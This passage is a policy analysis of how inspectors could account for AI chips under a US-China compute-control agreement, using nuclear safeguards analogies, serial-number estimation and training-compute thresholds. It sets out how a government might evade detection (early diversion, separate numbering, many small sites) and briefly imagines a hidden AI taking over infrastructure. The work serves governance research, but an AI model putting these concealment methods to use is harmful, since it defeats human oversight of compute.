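All of these measures work best on chips that enter the system when they are made. A country's first declaration covers chips that have already been through years of sales, resales and repairs, which inspectors can't observe after the fact.

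Adding new chips doesn't shrink an error in the opening figure, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones. Suppose the opening stock is 20.2 million H100e with a sigma of 2 percent, and monitors track every later chip perfectly. The floor is 1.3 million H100e on the first day. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches about 316 million H100e after three years. The floor is still 1.3 million, but that is now 0.4 percent of the stock, down from 6.6 percent.

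*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of a scenario discussed below, points out that ruling out a fixed amount of hidden computing power therefore requires verifying a growing percentage of the stock. A floor of 100,000 H100e requires a sigma of 0.15 percent when the stock is 20.2 million, but about 0.01 percent when it is 316 million.

Waiting for the old chips to wear out would take a long time. Even at the pessimistic failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 cluster, with 9 percent of chips failing permanently each year, 57 percent of a hidden stock would still work after six years.

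Old chips are also in places that a search of the largest technology companies would miss. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that later created the AI company DeepSeek, had one GPU when it started, 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to its founder. It then spent heavily on two data centers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that only four other companies in China, all major technology companies, had as many chips at the time.

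### Nuclear archaeology

Arms controllers have faced the same problem with plutonium. Several countries made large amounts of it for decades without inspectors, and any future declaration of how much they made would rely on old records. In *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), the physicist Steve Fetter proposed checking such records against physical traces left in the production plants.

Some reactors that made plutonium for weapons contain large blocks of graphite. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also strike trace impurities in the graphite and change the proportions of their isotopes. Much of the graphite stays in place after the fuel is removed, so inspectors can use a sample to estimate how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's lifetime, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made. At uranium enrichment plants, the leftover depleted uranium can serve a similar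 purpose.

The method can check a declaration, but it does not give a precise inventory. If a country had made 100 tonnes of plutonium and the estimate had a standard error of 2 percent, the smallest detectable omission would be 6.6 tonnes, or more than 800 significant quantities. Inspectors also have to know that a reactor exists before they can sample it.

The traces of past chip production are mostly business records of wafers started, chips packaged and tested, memory bought, and chips returned under warranty. The maintenance logs of lithography machines could also show roughly how many wafers a plant had processed, though not which products were on them. Chip plants leave no equivalent of irradiated graphite, and a plant's owner can edit its own files far more easily than the isotopes in graphite. The best evidence would therefore be copies held by someone else, such as a foreign memory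 maker or the company that services the machines.

Other countries hold much of that evidence for the chips that China imported. For chips that Huawei made, inspectors would need records from Chinese plants, because the public estimates differ too much to replace those records.

Serial numbers offer something closer to a physical trace. If a manufacturer numbers a product from 1 upwards, inspectors can estimate how many it made from a random sample of the chips they find:

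Estimated production = m + m ÷ k − 1

Here m is the highest number in the sample and k is the number of chips sampled. If inspectors read 1,000 serial numbers and the highest is 499,600, they would estimate that the manufacturer made about 500,100 chips, with a standard error of roughly 500. A declaration of 450,000 would be plainly too low. The inspectors could detect this without finding any of the hidden chips, because those chips were also numbered in the series.

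Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. They calculated that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942, while the conventional intelligence estimate had been 1,550. German records later gave the figure as 342 (Ruggles and Brodie, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, 1947).

Germany did not know that anyone was reading its serial numbers, but a government preparing for inspections could hide its most recent chips, which have the highest numbers, or have a domestic manufacturer number the hidden chips separately. Many manufacturers also use numbers that don't run in a simple sequence, so inspectors would need the manufacturer to explain the system. The method would probably work best on chips made before anyone expected an agreement.

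### What a prepared government might hide

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has published the most direct estimate of how much could go undetected at the start of an agreement. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a deal between the United States and China to regulate AI together. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to licensed data centers that the other side could inspect. Moving the chips would also provide a full physical inventory of everything declared.

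In the scenario's supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal (80 percent interval). The forecasters assume that both countries carry out their sides competently and that China starts diverting chips a year in advance. A diversion succeeds if the United States does not get unambiguous evidence of it.

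The figures in circulation for this estimate differ a good deal, partly because some are percentages and others are amounts. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the beginning of 2029, which makes it possible to put them on one scale:

| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
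| Median, given as a percentage | about 0.5% | 1 million |
| Median, given as an amount | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Existing chips not traced | 1.5% | 3 million |

The 500,000 figure is an assumption for one storyline, not a central estimate. The two medians would agree if the world stock were 300 million H100e instead of 200 million, so they may refer to different dates or versions of the estimate. The 1.5 million figure also does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

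The last row comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text. It reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, first by finding the largest data centers and then by following the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5 percent is probably the top of the interval, rounded, because the two numbers are so close. If so, the 1.5 percent is a pessimistic case rather than the expected result.

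The post also applies the figure to China's own chips, which would be a much stronger claim. China had between 5 and 10 percent of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's two measures. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of that, they would miss 0.075 to 0.15 percent of the world total, which is around or below the bottom of the forecasters' interval. The median diversion of 0.5 percent of the world's computing power would be 5 to 10 percent of China's stock.

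In another summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. That figure describes where chips are, but it doesn't show that an inspectorate could account for 99 percent of them if a government were hiding some.

A median of 0.5 percent is optimistic given today's records. Dividing it by 3.29 gives an equivalent sigma of 0.15 percent, which is close to the table's third row, while public estimates are near the first. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips already smuggled into China make up about 3 percent of the world stock, six times the 0.5 percent figure, though export controls are much weaker than the regime in Plan A.

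The comparison with sigma is loose, because unambiguous evidence has to be much stronger than a shortfall that triggers an accounting alarm. A government could trigger several alarms, explain each one away, and still count as successful under the AI Futures Project's definition.

The length of preparation also matters. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past 12 months. A government that began diverting chips a year before the deal could therefore draw on more than half of the stock while it was still passing through dealers and warehouses. With two years' notice, it could draw on 84 percent. Negotiations over an agreement like this would probably take longer than a year and be hard to keep secret.

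### Searching for what the records miss

Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about finding chips that the records have missed. They divide enforcement into controlling declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first of the three to become intractable as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

Part of their evidence is about cooling. A building with 10,000 H100e would cover only about 2,000 square meters but would probably need cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have them, so analysts could notice the building in satellite images. A building with 1,000 H100e could use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100e would fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

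The test results Koopmanschap and Barten cite fit this pattern but are limited. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that deliberate concealment has not been studied enough, and that they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e hidden this way.

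Electricity records would narrow the search only slightly. A site with 1,000 H100e draws about one megawatt around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centers use at least that much, and some factories and refrigerated warehouses have a similarly steady load.

Koopmanschap and Barten's findings are compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate. Their rough bound on the largest hidden cluster is also about a million chips, and both analyses rely on sales records to account for most of the stock. The AI Futures Project estimates how large the remainder could be in total, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether anyone could find those chips once they are in small buildings.

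Splitting a million H100e among 1,000 sites would make each site hard to detect but give investigators 1,000 chances to find one. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of exposure, through an employee, a supplier or an electricity bill, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be less than one in 10,000. At the same risk per site, a project with 20 sites of 1,000 H100e each would have an 82 percent chance of staying hidden. Finding one site would prove a violation but wouldn't reveal where the others were, unless the chips inside had serial numbers that led back to a common buyer.

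## How many missing chips would matter

Twenty hidden sites with 1,000 H100e each are a serious problem only if 20,000 H100e are enough to do something an agreement forbids. Nuclear inspectors judge missing material against a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. An equivalent threshold for chips has to start from the amount of computation the agreement bans.

### From operations to chips

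Most proposed limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, but during a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 percent of its peak speed, it performs

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

or about 1.25 × 10²² a year. The number of H100s needed for a training run is therefore

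chips = operations ÷ (1.25 × 10²² × years available)

Koopmanschap and Barten found training limits in only four of the eight proposals they compared. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, put the limit at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, both put it at 10²⁷ and would require licenses from 10²⁵. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

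| Training operations | H100s needed for a year | Corresponding limit or model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 8 | Limit on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | Limit on new models (Scher and colleagues) |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 240 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | Limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | Threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI |
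| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | xAI's Grok 4, by outside estimates |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | Limit in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre |

The number of missing chips that would be significant ranges from 80 under the strictest ban on new models to 80,000 under the loosest. This factor of 1,000 is much larger than the disagreement over the nuclear significant quantity, which critics want to divide by about eight.

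Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than the limit allows. Many of those models are free to download, so the draft sets a separate limit on training them further. Eight H100s could exceed that second limit in a year.

The figures in the table depend on how efficiently a violator uses the chips. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, and 50 percent utilization. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in two years, and 32 would reach it in one. They describe these assumptions as realistic but optimistic from the violator's point of view. An inspectorate wanting a safety margin might therefore divide every number in the table by 2.5.

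Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti and colleagues would cap it at 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size would take eight years to reach their training limit. Aguirre's cap is ten times as high and would let a cluster reach 10²⁷ operations in under ten months.

### Dividing the floors by the quantities

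The smallest diversion that accounting could detect can now be expressed in significant quantities:

| Accounts | Detection floor | In units of 80 chips (10²⁴) | In units of 8,000 (10²⁶) | In units of 40,000 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, public estimates | 4.8 million H100e | 60,000 | 600 | 120 |
| China, public estimates with smuggled chips | 1.0 million H100e | 12,500 | 125 | 25 |
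| Invented country, careful accounts | 63,000 chips | 790 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Invented country, good chip registry | 3,300 chips | 41 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The floor for an annual balance at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is about 33 significant quantities of plutonium. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, public estimates of China's chip stock give a floor about four times as high. At the same limit, a cooperating country that kept careful accounts would have a floor about a quarter of Rokkasho's, and a good registry would bring it below one significant quantity. But with a limit of 10²⁴, even the registry would leave a floor of 41 significant quantities, slightly higher than Rokkasho's.

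The last two rows assume that the missing chips are H100s. If the invented country's 63,000 chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, its floor would be 20 significant quantities (of 8,000 H100e each) instead of eight.

Known smuggling is also large on this scale. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China equals about 83 units of 8,000, and the low end of its interval equals 36. These chips are spread among many owners, so they could not readily be used for 83 forbidden training runs, but a government that collected a small fraction of them would have enough for one run.

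### How accurate the accounts would have to be

The floor is 3.29 sigma, so to detect the loss of 8,000 chips from a world stock of 20.2 million H100e, inspectors would need

σ = 8,000 ÷ 3.29 ≈ 2,430 H100e, or 0.012 percent of the stock

That is an error of about one chip in 8,300, or about a seventeenth of the 0.2 percent error the IAEA expects at uranium enrichment plants.

| Diversion to detect | Sigma required, as a share of 20.2 million H100e |
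|---|---|
| 80 | 0.00012% |
| 8,000 | 0.012% |
| 40,000 | 0.06% |
| 80,000 | 0.12% |
| 500,000 | 0.75% |

To detect 80 missing chips, sigma could be no more than 24 chips worldwide. No accounting system is likely to be that precise, and Scher and colleagues do not rely on one. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unregistered, and five such clusters could contain 80 chips. The draft forbids owners from linking these clusters or moving them to avoid monitoring, and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone accumulates chips. Enforcement at this scale would depend mostly on informants, intelligence and the difficulty of training a model across separate small clusters.

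The requirement is easier to meet for a single country. With a stock of a million chips, a sigma of 0.24 percent is low enough to detect the loss of 8,000, and nuclear plants already come close to that. But a violator could collect chips from several countries. Suppose 20 countries each have a million chips and a sigma of 0.24 percent, and someone takes 400 chips from each. The chance of an alarm in any one country would rise only from 5 percent to about 7 percent. If inspectors added the 20 balances together and their errors were independent, the chance of detecting the 8,000 missing chips would be only about 18 percent.

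Checking more often would make the problem somewhat easier. The table's quantities are for a violator who has a year, but Scher and colleagues want countries to update their registers every 90 days. If inspectors could also close a balance that often, a violator who wanted to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations between two balances would need about 32,000 H100s instead of 8,000. The IAEA uses similar reasoning in its timeliness goals for plutonium. But after an alarm, inspectors would still have to find the chips to stop the run, which might take longer than the rest of the run, so it would be risky to plan around the larger number.

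### Why the target moves

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year. If a certain dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, which 2,700 H100s could perform. If an agreement kept its limit at 10²⁶, its significant quantity would remain 8,000 chips, but those chips could produce a better model every year. To prevent the same ability, the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit.

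Meanwhile the stock grows, and a constant percentage error covers more chips. The next table starts with accounts just good enough to detect one significant quantity. It uses the longer-run growth rate of 3.3-fold a year:

| Years from now | World stock (H100e) | One significant quantity | Floor at a sigma of 0.012% | Floor in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 million | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
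| 1 | 67 million | 2,700 | 26,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 220 million | 890 | 87,000 | 98 |
| 3 | 726 million | 300 | 287,000 | 970 |

The floor gets about ten times worse each year (3.3 × 3) even though the records are as accurate as before. To keep detecting one significant quantity, inspectors would need a sigma of about one chip in eight million by the third year.

Both rates are uncertain. Sales of computing power have recently grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. The efficiency figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the number of operations needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 percent interval is five to 14 months, or an annual gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The floor worsens by a factor of 4.5 a year if both rates are at the low end and by about 17 if both are at the high end.

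Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would cut the significant quantity from 8,000 chips to about 1,100. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical agency could lower the legal limits immediately, faster than anyone could improve the accounts. The change would last 30 days, and the governments on the agency's council could then make it permanent.

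Eventually the definition of an AI chip would have to change as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the verification report by Scher and Thiergart describes most ordinary processors and gaming cards as too weak to need monitoring for now, but predicts that governments will have to revise this as algorithms improve. A broader definition would make accounting harder than a smaller significant quantity would, because the opening stock would then include millions of devices that their owners had never registered, many of them in people's homes.

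An agreement could slow changes in the significant quantity and the chip stock. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient algorithms and letting the council limit chip production. If both measures worked perfectly, these changes would stop, and accounts that were once good enough would remain so. A production limit seems much easier to enforce than a research restriction, because a few plants make nearly all the chips, while a researcher can test an idea on a small cluster. If efficiency still improved threefold a year but the stock stayed the same, the floor would get three times worse each year instead of ten times worse.

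### A share of the world's computing power

An inspectorate could avoid much of this problem by defining the significant quantity as a percentage of the world's stock. If only a diversion of 1 percent mattered, the inspectorate would need a sigma of 0.3 percent, however large the stock became. Whether that would be safe depends on what a small hidden project could achieve while everyone else had far more computing power.

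The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes the most detailed case for measuring missing chips as a share of total computing power. In its scenario, roughly half of the 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, about 200 times the 500,000 in a covert Chinese project. The forecasters think the covert project would progress slowly because computing power is one of the main drivers of AI research.

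Critics consider the same 500,000 H100e a large number. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough to train GPT-4 about 300 times. They amount to more than 6,000 "significant quantities" as Scher and colleagues define the term. The forecasters' median estimate of what China could divert is higher, at 1 to 1.5 million H100e.

The disagreement rests on several assumptions that are hard to test.

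How long a covert project would take depends on how much computing power affects the speed of progress. A reader of the scenario objected that the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044 to get there. Taking 14 years to do one year's work with a two-hundredth of the computing power implies that the speed of progress is roughly proportional to the square root of computing power. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the relationship for a project of this kind. If speed were proportional to the cube root instead, the same project would take about six years. If the square root is right but the project has 1.5 million H100e, it would take about eight.

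**How many ideas leak.** The scenario requires AI research to be public, so a covert project could read about every new algorithm. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this benefit by having lawful developers improve their models mainly with more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. It also points out that some improvements, such as large collections of training tasks, are hard to pass on, and others work well only at a large scale. One participant in the discussion of the scenario thinks about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but cites no evidence.

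Another participant expects researchers to discover and publish a learning method that runs on modest hardware, which would make even a small number of hidden chips dangerous. Google published the transformer openly and its competitors built products on it, which is evidence that important ideas spread. But the transformer still needed ever larger clusters to reach its present abilities, so it is weaker evidence that a future idea would make large clusters unnecessary.

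Keeping research secret might not solve this. The alternative proposed in the same discussion was to restrict new findings to cleared researchers, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. A critic replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method, and each could use it without the other finding out.

A project with 0.25 percent of the world's computing power is unlikely to overtake the leaders. That is reassuring if the danger is one country gaining a military or economic advantage, because lawful developers would have better models and far more chips to run them on. But Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligent AI anywhere could destroy humanity, and that defenses against some of its weapons might not exist. On that view, the danger from the project doesn't depend on how many chips its rivals have.

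No one has observed an AI of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. One critic compares chips with brains. By one rough estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as an H100 at its peak, so 500,000 H100s would in theory match the computing power of half a million human brains. But estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to make one H100 do what a person can do. The comparison shows that hardware alone might not prevent such a project from succeeding, but it is little help in estimating how soon the project would succeed.

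The argument from shares holds only if lawful developers keep building data centers. If an agreement closed the chip plants and let old chips wear out, hidden chips would become a growing share of the total. The AI Futures Project accepts this point. One of its members suggested that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage if the world kept expanding its computing power, but might bring a real one if the world had dismantled its chip industry. Over a decade or more, the hidden project could also improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred.

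But governments frightened enough to destroy their chip plants might not want to run a covert project, and the project's chips would gradually fail without replacements. A hidden AI would also have fewer data centers and robots to take over in such a world. If the lawful stock were large, by contrast, a government could openly break the agreement and redirect declared chips to forbidden work within days, without having hidden any.

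A percentage therefore seems defensible for an agreement that allows rapid growth and is mainly about the balance of power. The significant quantity has to be an absolute number if the agreement is meant to prevent a particular kind of AI from existing at all. This is a problem for accounting, because the strictest agreements would need the most accurate inventories.

### No critical mass

The nuclear significant quantity is a policy choice based partly on physics. Below a certain mass, which depends on the design, plutonium cannot sustain the chain reaction needed for a bomb, and extra time does not make up for the shortfall.

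Half as many chips can often do the same job in twice the time. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 8,000 H100s about a year, 16,000 about six months, and 4,000 about two years. The chips need enough combined memory to hold the model, and a run that lasts too long may be obsolete before it ends, but neither limit sets a sharp minimum number of chips. A significant quantity for chips therefore depends on two choices, a number of operations and a deadline, and reasonable governments could disagree about both.

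If training can be split among many sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect, an inspectorate cannot ignore a cluster just because it is too small for a forbidden run by itself. The number of people needed to run the sites may set a more useful minimum cluster size than the hardware does. Baker and colleagues expect an extremely decentralized network to need many accomplices, any of whom might talk. A violator who splits 8,000 chips into 500 groups of 16 gains little if each group has its own technician.

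Research makes the quantity harder to choose. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for a training run below 10²² operations, which one H100 could complete in about ten months. In a year, 8,000 H100s could do one run of 10²⁶ operations or 10,000 runs of 10²². None of the small runs would produce a powerful model, but researchers use such experiments to find more efficient algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips needed for the large run. The draft bans such research and relies on interviews, informants and intelligence to detect it, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

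Instead of training a new model, a government that already has a capable one may also use diverted chips to run more copies of it, for example to write software, break into computers or do AI research. As MIRI points out, most chips that run AI models can also train them, so inspectors who find 8,000 chips missing cannot infer which use they are for.

A limit on training operations doesn't help determine how many copies of a model would be too many. Running 10,000 copies of a model that finds weaknesses in software might do somewhat more damage than running 5,000, with no point at which the number suddenly becomes a violation. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone creates a model that is dangerous to run, because controlling its use afterwards would require much more intrusive inspections. If such a model already existed when an agreement began, the significant quantity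 would depend on how many chips the model needed to do harm, and for some models a single server could be enough.
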